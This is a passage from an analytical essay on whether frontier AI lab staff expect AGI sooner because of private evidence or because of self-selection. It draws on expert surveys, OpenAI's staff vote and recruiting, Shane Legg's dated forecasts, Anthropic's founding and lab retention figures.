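| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 2061 |
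| 2019 | 2 conferences | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 2042 |

HLMI in these surveys means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except in the 2019 survey, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. In each survey, the researchers collected three points from each respondent, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, fitted a curve through them, and combined the curves. The last column gives the year when the combined curve reaches 50%.

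Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the 2016 answers. They left the survey's subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views on AGI would not be more likely to respond, and 21% of the researchers they invited responded. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. But their statistical analysis of what predicted earlier dates covered gender, citations, seniority, region and question wording, but not employer.

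*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) did include employer in its analysis of the 2019 answers. In the fullest model, academics' timelines were just under a fifth longer than other respondents', a difference well short of statistical significance. The 95% interval runs from about 16% shorter to about 69% longer. If the typical author outside academia expected HLMI in 40 years, the typical academic's figure could be anywhere between 34 and 67, so the result is compatible with no gap and with a gap of more than two decades. The comparison also groups frontier labs with every other company that publishes machine learning research. Academics were also more likely to respond, making up 80% of respondents but 68% of a sample of non-respondents.

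*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a single date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for all respondents in each of its 2022 and 2023 surveys. It also reports that respondents from the two original conferences and the four added venues held similar views, and that those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner than those with degrees from North America. Neither comparison separates respondents who work at AI labs from the rest.

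The December 2024 answers appeared only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey team wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. The response rate was about 10%, down from the 15% that AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports for 2023. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 replies. It believes the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the team found names.

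This weakness will grow as long as the labs keep their work unpublished, because the survey can't reach researchers who leave a university for a lab and stop publishing. If those who move are mostly believers in scaling, the remaining authors will be more sceptical than the field as a whole.

### Other reasons for a gap of decades

Some differences between groups in the author surveys are as large as the insider gap. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Nobody has suggested that the respondents who studied in Asia had private information about AI. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2019, although they warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A lab could therefore have shorter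 timelines than a university department partly because its staff studied in different countries.

The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and others gave the chance that it would exist by certain years. According to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) with the first wording and 34 years away (about 2057) with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Lab leaders who name a year are answering something like the first question, so comparing their forecasts with 2047 instead of 2040 widens the gap by seven years.

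The difference is even larger when researchers ask about occupations instead of tasks. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues don't know why. Many respondents may have no settled forecast and construct one when they see the question. Lab staff, who hear the subject discussed every week, may have more stable answers. That would be a real difference from outsiders, but not evidence of better judgement.

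The gap also depends on which outside panel is used. Hassabis's forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2029 is about two decades earlier than the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but only 13 or 14 years earlier than the AI authors' forecast of 2042. The AI authors were forecasting a harder milestone, and they answered almost two years before he spoke.

### LEAP and its experts

That institute's forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as mapping the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public, and the reasons behind them. The panel also includes policy specialists, and the institute asks superforecasters the same questions.

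In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 round, the median superforecaster's date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The institute also asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. AI Impacts had found that the closer people worked to AGI, the sooner they expected it, except for futurists. Superforecasters don't fit that order either, because they are generalists but expect faster AI progress than the experts do.

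LEAP also shows how much experts disagree. In earlier answers summarized by the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. The optimistic quarter forecast that drugs discovered by AI would account for 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the pessimistic quarter forecast 10%. Since the effect of selection grows with the square of the spread of opinion, a lab that recruited mainly from the optimistic quarter could end up far from the panel's median without changing its recruits' views.

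Some of the panel's questions ask experts to predict one another's answers. The average expert expected 23% of the panelists to say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. Wladawsky-Berger repeats an early statement that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected this wording after readers objected that nobody had asked the experts for such a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be slower can still expect about a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question also depends on other panelists' answers, because it requires a majority of them to agree that AGI has arrived. An expert who thinks the others will be slow to acknowledge AGI will give a later date for that agreement than for AGI itself.

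LEAP's only evidence on employers is an early comparison of industry respondents with the other expert groups. It found no systematic difference, but only 20 of the 76 industry respondents came from leading AI companies. If those 20 expected AGI twenty years earlier than everyone else, and the other 56 held the same views as experts outside industry, the industry average would be only about five years earlier than that of the other experts. A gap of that size is easy to miss among people who disagree by decades. The 20 were also willing to answer an outside institute's questions every month, so they may not be typical of their companies.

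### Optimists in business

Experts in other fields have been too optimistic about subjects they know well. In *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and technology foresight* (2004), the economist Gunther Tichy examined this problem using Delphi surveys, which question a panel of experts repeatedly and show them a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. Tichy found that the experts who rated their own knowledge highest were more optimistic than the others, especially those who worked in business.

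The finding fits self-selection, since people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to specialise in it and to join a company developing it. Working on the technology would also produce the same result. After ten years, people know how they solved past problems but may think too little about what happens once the technology leaves the laboratory, such as whether customers will buy it. People in business also have products to sell.

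Self-rating adds another difficulty, because confident people may overrate both their knowledge and the technology. Some of the top experts in business may also have known about successful prototypes that their competitors had not seen, which would fit the private-evidence explanation. We can't separate these causes using the experts' answers alone. Selection and involvement probably both contribute, since selection determines who becomes a specialist and the work then gives specialists more reasons to be hopeful. Tichy's study does show that the pattern isn't limited to AGI, and that working in business is associated with more optimism than expertise alone is.

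### The labs themselves

No published survey appears to have drawn a random sample of frontier-lab staff. That would require staff lists, which only the companies have. Conference programmes are a poor substitute because they miss engineers and managers, as well as researchers whose employers don't let them publish. OpenAI has held a vote among its own staff, but outsiders can't check the results or compare them with a control group.

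Even studies that recruit people from industry tend to combine them with others. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's newsletter by Klement, describes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that questioned 27 AI industry specialists, 25 AI policy experts, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers merged the industry and policy specialists into one group of AI experts. This group and the public thought rapid progress by 2030 somewhat more likely than the superforecasters did, the reverse of the order in LEAP's 2026 forecasts. Klement suspects that the AI experts forecast higher economic growth partly to promote their own business. However, nearly half of them work on policy and have less commercial reason to do so.

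The closest thing to a direct comparison is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from labs including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that AI would improve itself at an explosive rate. This is consistent with the insider gap, but it concerns the speed of progress after AI begins to do AI research, not the date of AGI. A sample of 25 prominent people is also too small to measure a gap between two populations.

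Surveys of the labs should also report how much forecasts vary, not just the average. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people revised, Sarma, Bhatt et al. (2026) observe that colleagues with similar training often look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about timelines. If this is also true inside the frontier labs, any private evidence their staff share is not strong enough to make them agree, and a single lab forecast hides the disagreement that outsiders would most like to see.

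## OpenAI: recruiting by mission and the staff vote on AGI

A vote that OpenAI held among its employees is the closest thing to a public record of what frontier-lab staff expected. In early 2020, half of them expected AGI within fifteen years, while AI researchers elsewhere gave human-level machines a 50% chance by 2060. OpenAI had spent the previous four years recruiting people who wanted to build AGI, which may explain part of the gap.

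### The pitch to recruits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 and named AGI as its goal from the start, which was close to disreputable among researchers. In a November 2024 interview with Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, Altman recalled that when OpenAI was recruiting, this goal drew the attention of the "good young people" and the derision of the "mediocre old people" (Ochtarcus' transcript, *How To Build The Future*). He was about thirty, and the oldest of the group by some margin.

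In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), the interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI had won so much of the best research talent, often for much less money than its competitors offered. Altman answered that the pitch was "just come build AGI", an idea so heretical that "you filter out 99% of the world" and keep the talented, original thinkers. He told the story again in June 2025, in a conversation transcribed as The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware*, this time adding that the remaining 1% included many smart people who had nowhere else to go.

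All three interviews give Altman's own account, a decade later, after his bet had paid off. The 99% is a figure of speech, and "nowhere else to go" is an exaggeration, since DeepMind had the same goal and, as Altman says in the same conversation, seemed "impossibly far ahead". But the mechanism he describes is plausible and matches Schneider's attraction step almost exactly. Altman presents it as a way of selecting for talent, but it must also have selected for belief in that goal.

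Modest pay would have strengthened the self-selection, since it gave doubters no financial reason to apply. An early web page on OpenAI's mission described a full-time staff of 60 who would work towards it "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

The founders also agreed on a method. Altman told Y Combinator that their core beliefs were that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) works and that it improves with scale. They already knew that larger networks performed better, but not how predictable the improvement was, which they measured only some years later. "It was a hunch first", he said, and the data followed.

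OpenAI's founders were scaling believers before OpenAI had any private evidence. Some of them may have brought unpublished knowledge from elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, for example, came from Google. But results from inside OpenAI can't have caused any gap between the founders' views and the field's in January 2016.

Altman insists that the group followed the data once it had some, and dropped many ideas it had been sure of. If so, people hired for a conviction can still abandon it, but he doesn't say how often they did.

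### Pay and the charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promises to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit. It also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

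The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020), a profile in *MIT Technology Review* that examined how the staff treated the charter. One passage, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), reports that the company tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the charter. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and then the chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture". Hao also described the company as obsessed with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff.

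The charter also had some legal force. When the non-profit set up a for-profit company in 2019, OpenAI announced that all employees and investors would sign an agreement putting the charter ahead of their own financial stake. The paperwork opened with this condition in a large purple box.

None of this required anyone to expect AGI soon. The charter describes the timeline as uncertain, and an employee could have followed it fully while expecting AGI in 2070. OpenAI rewarded commitment to a purpose, but committed employees probably tended to have shorter timelines, because it is hard to organise a working life around something that will arrive after retirement. Tying pay to the charter would therefore have favoured people with short timelines without anyone asking them for a date. It would also have given less convinced employees a reason to sound convinced, which widens the gap in stated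 views without changing what people believe.

The financial stake sorted people more directly. In the spring of 2019, when OpenAI had no business model, Altman told an audience that the company would build AGI and then have it work out how to earn investors a return. When people laughed, he replied that this was what he actually believed, as Merchant recounts in an essay for the AI Now Institute. OpenAI had hardly any business apart from the prospect of AGI, so a share of the company might be worth a fortune to an applicant who agreed with Altman and very little to one who thought AGI was fifty years off.

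### The vote

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. According to Hao, they mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely. By the time of her profile, half the lab was betting that AGI would probably arrive within 15 years, or by about 2035. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues first surveyed in 2019 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, 25 years later.

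Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The charter defines AGI as machines that outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, a lower bar than the 2019 survey's. Müller and Bostrom's older survey used a definition closer to the charter's, and the most cited AI authors who answered it gave 2050. That date would shrink the gap to 15 years, although they answered some seven years before Hao's profile.

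The staff may not have had the charter's definition in mind when they voted. In the Big Think interview *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a joke from her early reporting on the company that every employee would define AGI differently. With different definitions, two employees who expected the same progress could vote for 2030 and 2050.

The form of the question also affects the answer. People who vote on a date for fun probably name the year they think most likely, which tends to be earlier than the year by which they would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. AGI can't arrive before today but could be delayed by many decades, so someone whose best single guess is 2035 might easily put the 50% mark at 2045.

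The outside figure is no more reliable. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken part in the 2016 survey and found that the group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Measured against this group, the gap is 41 years. Three years of public progress had not persuaded them that human-level AI was any closer. If OpenAI's staff had grown more confident over the same period, they had either seen other evidence or interpreted the same events differently.

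Colleagues' influence could also account for some of the difference. When people treat a vote as a social occasion, newcomers learn what the usual answer is. In his interview with Y Combinator, Altman said that "no one is immune to peer pressure" and that the best you can do is pick good peers. He was talking about start-up founders, but the point also applies to researchers who work together.

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, surveyed its staff in 2023 and published the results. Of 23 respondents, 18 gave a usable date for AGI, and the most popular answers were 2030 and 2035. Conjecture thinks the Metaculus forecast at the time, 2031, probably anchored its employees' answers. The published results at least show how many people declined to give a date, including one who rejected the premise of the question. A statement such as "half the lab" leaves out such answers.

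### How much selection would it take?

We can work out how strong selection would have to be to produce the vote by itself. Suppose that in 2020 the timelines of AI researchers were normally distributed around 40 years (2060), with a standard deviation of 20 years. If a lab hired only from the fifth of the field with the shortest timelines, its median employee would be at the 10th percentile of the field. That is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, and

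40 − 1.28 × 20 ≈ 14 years.

This is slightly earlier than the date by which half of OpenAI expected AGI. If the right outside date for the charter's definition is 2050, the lab could have recruited evenly from the 45% of researchers with the shortest timelines and still have reached a median of 15 years. Altman's filter, which removed 99%, would have been far stronger than necessary. The standard deviation of 20 years is a guess. If it were 10 years, the first calculation would require a filter almost as severe as Altman's. But opinion in the field certainly spanned decades, so selection alone could have produced the whole result.

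Private evidence could also have produced the shorter timelines at OpenAI. By 2019 its researchers were measuring how steadily language models improved with size, but they did not publish the measurements until January 2020, after Zhang and colleagues had run their survey. Staff who had seen the measurements had a good reason to shorten their timelines, and the outsiders in the survey had not seen them.

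OpenAI's internal results do not seem to have settled the matter. The staff's estimates still differed widely, although they worked at the same small lab. Musk, who had helped found the company, saw GPT-1, its first GPT language model, and was unimpressed. According to Altman, who has since become his rival, Musk wrote in an email around that time that OpenAI had a 0% chance of success. Musk was judging the company's prospects, not the date of AGI, but he had inside access and drew the opposite conclusion from the people who stayed.

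The vote does not show what staff believed before they joined OpenAI, and no public data tracks how their forecasts changed afterward. OpenAI could easily have collected this data by asking recruits in their first week when they expected AGI, then comparing their answers with their votes in later years. If newcomers already said 2035, selection would be the likely cause. If they arrived saying 2060 and moved to 2035 within two years, the cause would be something that happened at work, which could be either evidence they saw there or the influence of colleagues.

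Outsiders have since moved much closer to the staff's answer. By December 2024 the 50% date in the large survey of AI authors had fallen to 2042, closing 18 years of the 25-year gap even though that survey used a stricter definition. This counts against the idea that OpenAI had merely collected people with an eccentric opinion. It doesn't show that the staff had private evidence in 2020, because people who were right about scaling on a hunch would look just as good today.

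### After ChatGPT

Altman remembers setting three goals in an early planning session, one of which was never to employ more than 120 people. A copy of Wikipedia's *OpenAI* puts the staff at more than 2,000 in 2024, and *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) puts it at about 4,000. If all 60 employees from the early mission page were still there, they would make up about 1.5% of the company.

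By Altman's account, OpenAI's pitch that it was building AGI worked because almost everybody else thought the goal was crazy. He told the June 2025 audience that talent is very hard to concentrate if you are doing the same thing as everyone else. Several of the world's richest companies now say they are building AGI. The pitch may still separate people who want to work on AI from people who don't, but it no longer does much to separate OpenAI's applicants from Meta's.

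OpenAI now pays enough that a sceptic who would never have taken a pay cut for the mission in 2016 could join for the salary alone. Research scientists earn salaries of $245,000 to $685,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*. Stock awards average another $1.5 million per employee, which The Decoder puts at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, though a few very large awards can raise an average like this. In August 2025, according to Calcalist, OpenAI also gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses of several million dollars each. It was competing with Meta, whose offers reportedly ran to hundreds of millions.

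Most of the pay is in stock, which should still favour optimists, but an employee can now value the shares highly just by expecting ChatGPT to go on selling, whereas in 2019 they would have had to believe in AGI. The Decoder's figures imply that OpenAI's projected revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, since awards of $1.5 million to each of 4,000 people come to $6 billion, which was 46.2% of that revenue.

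Current job advertisements point the same way. One for a payments engineer asks for people who are "pragmatic, collaborative, and energized" by building systems that OpenAI considers essential to its long-term mission and sustainability. Another, for someone to train technical sales staff, prefers experience in solutions engineering and instructional design. It describes OpenAI's aim as making sure that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" benefits humanity, a milder phrase than the charter's. The company is also hiring a manager to run commission schemes for sales and partnerships, so it now pays some of its staff by what they sell, which is very different from paying for adherence to the charter. The introductions to the advertisements still mention the mission. OpenAI's *Compensation Business Partner, GTM*, an advertisement for a specialist in sales pay, says the compensation team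 rewards the people who will ensure AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI does not ask for applicants' views on AGI timelines in any of these advertisements. But they are for commercial and product jobs, where one would least expect the question, and the company may still look for belief when it hires researchers. The evidence on this is poor. ResumeGeni, a careers site, tells candidates to expect an interview round on mission and values where they must discuss the mission in some depth, but a candidate can prepare for that in an evening. OpenAI's residency, a training route into the company, seems to test ability more than belief. Fortune (2025) reported that it required no degree or work history, only mathematics and programming at the level of a full-time hire.

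Staff accounts don't show when OpenAI's recruits expect AGI. Zero G Talent, a recruiting site, cites the former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen as saying that the company's code is uneven because the people writing it range from experienced ex-Google engineers to new PhDs. This shows only that OpenAI now recruits from many places.

OpenAI's leaders have become less insistent on the term AGI. In January 2025 Altman called it "a very sloppy term" and said you could find people who would apply it to any of the five levels OpenAI uses to measure progress (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). In April 2026 he published a new set of principles, though the charter is still on the company's website. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, judged that the new principles put less weight on AGI than the company once had, and heise online largely agreed in *OpenAI redefines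 its mission* (2026).

Researchers probably still sort themselves by belief to some extent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for a company that is putting a lot of resources into them. This is a conjecture about careers in general, and he offered no data. It is sensible for researchers who can earn a fortune at any of several labs, because they are free to choose by conviction, but it applies much less to accountants.

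OpenAI's growth would therefore make a new staff vote difficult to compare with the old one. A lab might begin with 500 researchers who expect AGI in 8 years on average, and later have 1,000 researchers who expect it in 5 years and 3,000 other employees who expect it in 15. The company's average would rise from 8 years to 12.5, and a newspaper could report that insiders had become less confident, even though the people who train the models now expected AGI sooner. Outsiders would need separate results for researchers, preferably those who joined before the money arrived.

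## DeepMind and Anthropic: founders who held the view first

Shane Legg published predicted dates for human-level AI on his blog before he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, so no result from inside the company can have influenced his forecasts. OpenAI's staff vote lacks such a written record of earlier beliefs. Anthropic's founders are a harder case because they had worked at OpenAI, where several of them helped produce the evidence that later persuaded other people of scaling.

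### Legg's dates

In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. The post gave a more precise forecast, with a most likely year, a mean and a 90% range, which he repeated at the end of 2011. When Dwarkesh Patel read the forecast back to him in the 2023 podcast *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

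| Date | What Legg was forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI, barring a disaster such as nuclear war | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 |
| 2023 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", by the same standard as in 2023 | 50% by 2028 |

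The last row comes from a 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's own podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, in which Legg put minimal AGI one to five years away and guessed it would take about two. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* adds that he expects "full AGI", which would match even the most exceptional human thinkers, three to six years after that.

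Legg said his 2011 forecast followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, so we can convert it to a 50% date. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, that date is about 2027, which means his 50% date moved by about a year between 2011 and 2025. The probability he gave to late dates changed more. In 2009 his range left only about 5% for dates after 2036, if he split the remaining 10% evenly between dates before and after the range. In an interview from around 2011 he gave 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which leaves 10% for dates after 2050.

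All the evidence in the 2009 post was public or came from academic colleagues. Legg plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted a machine capable of 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. (The first on the official list arrived in 2022.) He concluded that computing power would probably not hold AGI back and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Neuroscience made him hopeful about that, because the brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in a form that computer scientists already understood. The cortex was much harder to explain, but he guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within ten years.

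In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, asked how Legg could be 90% confident when equally capable people disagreed. Legg, who had not yet co-founded DeepMind, answered that hardly anyone he knew followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power together. The few he had asked gave similar estimates, but he admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias", both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all three.

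Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who strongly disagreed with Legg's estimates. Legg hoped Tenenbaum was right but gave his opinion little weight, because he didn't expect cognitive science to help much in building AGI. He conceded that he hadn't read a lot of work in the field. Van den Steen's model predicts this kind of disagreement.

### The first recruits

Hassabis's own early forecast is harder to establish. In a 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, he cited Legg's blog posts and said the two had predicted AGI about 20 years after 2010. He said the field was "pretty much on track" and his view had not really changed. But Legg's posts implied 15 to 18 years, and Hassabis's own public forecasts moved by several years during 2026. A founder's memory of an early prediction is weaker evidence than a dated post, especially once the prediction looks accurate.

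He described the atmosphere in which DeepMind recruited in *Google DeepMind CEO* (2026), an interview for the investment firm Sequoia. He recalled that academics rolled their eyes when the founders hinted that they were going to work on AI. The founders thought others had overlooked what deep learning, reinforcement learning and graphics chips could do together, and they felt as if they were guarding a secret.

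Neither Hassabis nor Legg describes testing recruits' beliefs in these interviews, but the stigma around AGI would have kept some skeptics away. In 2009 Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would call them cranks. Joining a company that openly pursued AGI put a researcher's reputation at risk, which made most sense for someone who thought the company might succeed.

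The stigma affected even people who already took AGI seriously. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first hire for AGI safety in about 2013. The recruit had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time, because he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career. A sceptic would have had even less reason to take that risk.

People also had reasons to join DeepMind that didn't depend on expecting AGI soon. Hassabis says he would have devoted his life to AI whatever happened, and that even a failure would have been an original one. A recruit who felt the same could have joined even if they didn't expect AGI until 2070. Location also mattered, because a machine-learning graduate who wanted to stay in London and do ambitious research had few other places to go. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he chose London partly because American companies were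 overlooking its talent, and that he expected no competition for four or five years. Like Billsberry's applicants to British utilities, some of DeepMind's early staff may have cared more about the occupation than the employer.

### Anthropic's founders and the evidence at OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he has held the same hypothesis since 2017. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he described "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", an internal document he wrote at OpenAI. In it he argued that clever techniques matter much less than the amount of computing power and a few other basic ingredients. The document was not specifically about language models, since OpenAI and DeepMind were also scaling up game-playing systems. He recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would date the document to 2018.

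The document predates GPT-3, but Amodei was already working at OpenAI and could see its unpublished experiments. Private evidence from OpenAI could therefore have caused his belief, whereas Legg's 2009 post is too early for private evidence from DeepMind to have caused his.

His reasons for believing in scaling make it more likely that such evidence mattered. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why scaling works. He called it "almost entirely an empirical fact", which people could sense from the data in several places. Someone who believes something for empirical reasons must have seen results, though not necessarily secret ones.

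By the time OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, Amodei's team had made up its mind about scaling. He told the investment firm a16z that some people saw the model as a bot that translated badly, while his team saw no reason why the improvement should stop. The team may also have had unpublished measurements, but much of the disagreement was about how to interpret a result that everybody could see.

GPT-3 was much larger, and Amodei told a16z that its ability to write Python code really surprised him. He had expected a bigger model to be better, but he hadn't expected this ability. The surprise seems to have changed his view of what scaling would produce and how soon, more than his view of whether scaling worked.

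But this evidence soon became public. OpenAI published its scaling measurements in January 2020 and announced GPT-3 that May. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern observed that the benefits of size had kept growing, to the surprise of most people, including himself. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. By then, outsiders had been able to study the main results for months, but most still did not expect AGI soon.

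The results also can't explain why some people left OpenAI while others stayed, because the people who stayed had seen them too. Frontier Voices, a machine-written digest of interviews and so a poor source, says that Anthropic was founded partly out of conviction about scaling and that Amodei spent years persuading OpenAI's leaders. But those leaders had paid for GPT-3, so they must have been largely persuaded before he left. The two groups probably differed on something else, such as how a company should handle the risks.

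According to the same digest, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI's team thought in 2015 that AGI depended mainly on ideas, but by 2017 had come to favour computing power. This fits badly with Altman's memory that OpenAI was founded with a hunch about scale. If Brockman is right, evidence persuaded some of OpenAI's scaling believers while they worked there, and Anthropic's founders would then have been selected for that belief.

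Those founders had already been selected once, since OpenAI had recruited people who wanted to build AGI. Amodei also had personal reasons to want rapid progress. His father died of an illness that, according to Big Technology, went from 50% fatal to 95% curable within four years of his death. This shows that Amodei cared about the speed of science before he worked on AI, though it doesn't make his forecast wrong.

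Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety. They may have reached their views separately, but an outsider who hears the same forecast from founders of DeepMind and Anthropic shouldn't count it as two independent opinions.

### Who stays, and why

Anthropic's stated mission is to help the world make a safe transition through transformative AI, which should appeal most to people who expect that transition soon. Amodei has also declined to match the enormous offers Meta made to some of his staff, because he thinks it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. OODA Loop reports that he says employees are staying anyway. The policy probably discourages people who care mostly about money, whether or not Anthropic intends it to.

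The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, so they are not a neutral count. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Fortune (2025) instead describes the group as employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had barely started.

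| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The last column, which Fortune (2026) took from the research company Zeki Data, is newer and doesn't come from an investor. It shows arrivals per departure among research and advanced engineering staff, which isn't a measure of retention. If two labs with 1,000 researchers each lose 50, and one hires 1,100 while the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2. Anthropic's 22 may therefore reflect fast hiring more than the loyalty of its researchers.

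SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. If SignalFire counted moves without adjusting for headcount, size and growth could explain part of this as well, because a small, fast-growing company has many vacancies and few employees for others to poach.

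A shared belief in Anthropic's mission would explain its high retention, but so would the rising value of its shares. An engineer who has $4 million of unvested Anthropic shares and expects them to triple could turn down $10 million from Meta without caring about the mission. Good managers, interesting work and plenty of computing power would keep people too. Companies also pay staff to stay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI has offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

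Low retention is just as ambiguous. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, when many of the people in SignalFire's sample had just joined. A laid-off engineer lowers Meta's retention rate as much as one who quit after losing faith in its plans.

A lab's ability to attract and keep researchers can depend heavily on the job market, as DeepMind shows. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about 2. Over roughly the same period, its share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6%, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*. Hassabis now had to compete with other labs for researchers. Of those who left over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least three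 in five moved to another company that is trying to build AGI, which suggests that few of them had given up on building it.

The retention figures limit how much selective attrition can shorten a lab's average timeline. Suppose timelines inside a lab are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 years, and 20% of the staff leave within two years. Even if everyone who left had a longer timeline than everyone who stayed, the average among the remaining staff would fall by only about 1.8 years. With 36% leaving, as at Meta, it would fall by about 2.9 years. If Anthropic's staff expect AGI decades before outsiders do, departures on this scale can't be the main reason.

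### What an unchanged date can show

Legg's forecast is unusual because he kept the same date. The *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes a study Stuart Armstrong presented that year, which found that many predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether people made them in the 1950s or the 2000s. If Legg had followed this pattern, he would have told Patel in 2023 to expect AGI between 2038 and 2048.

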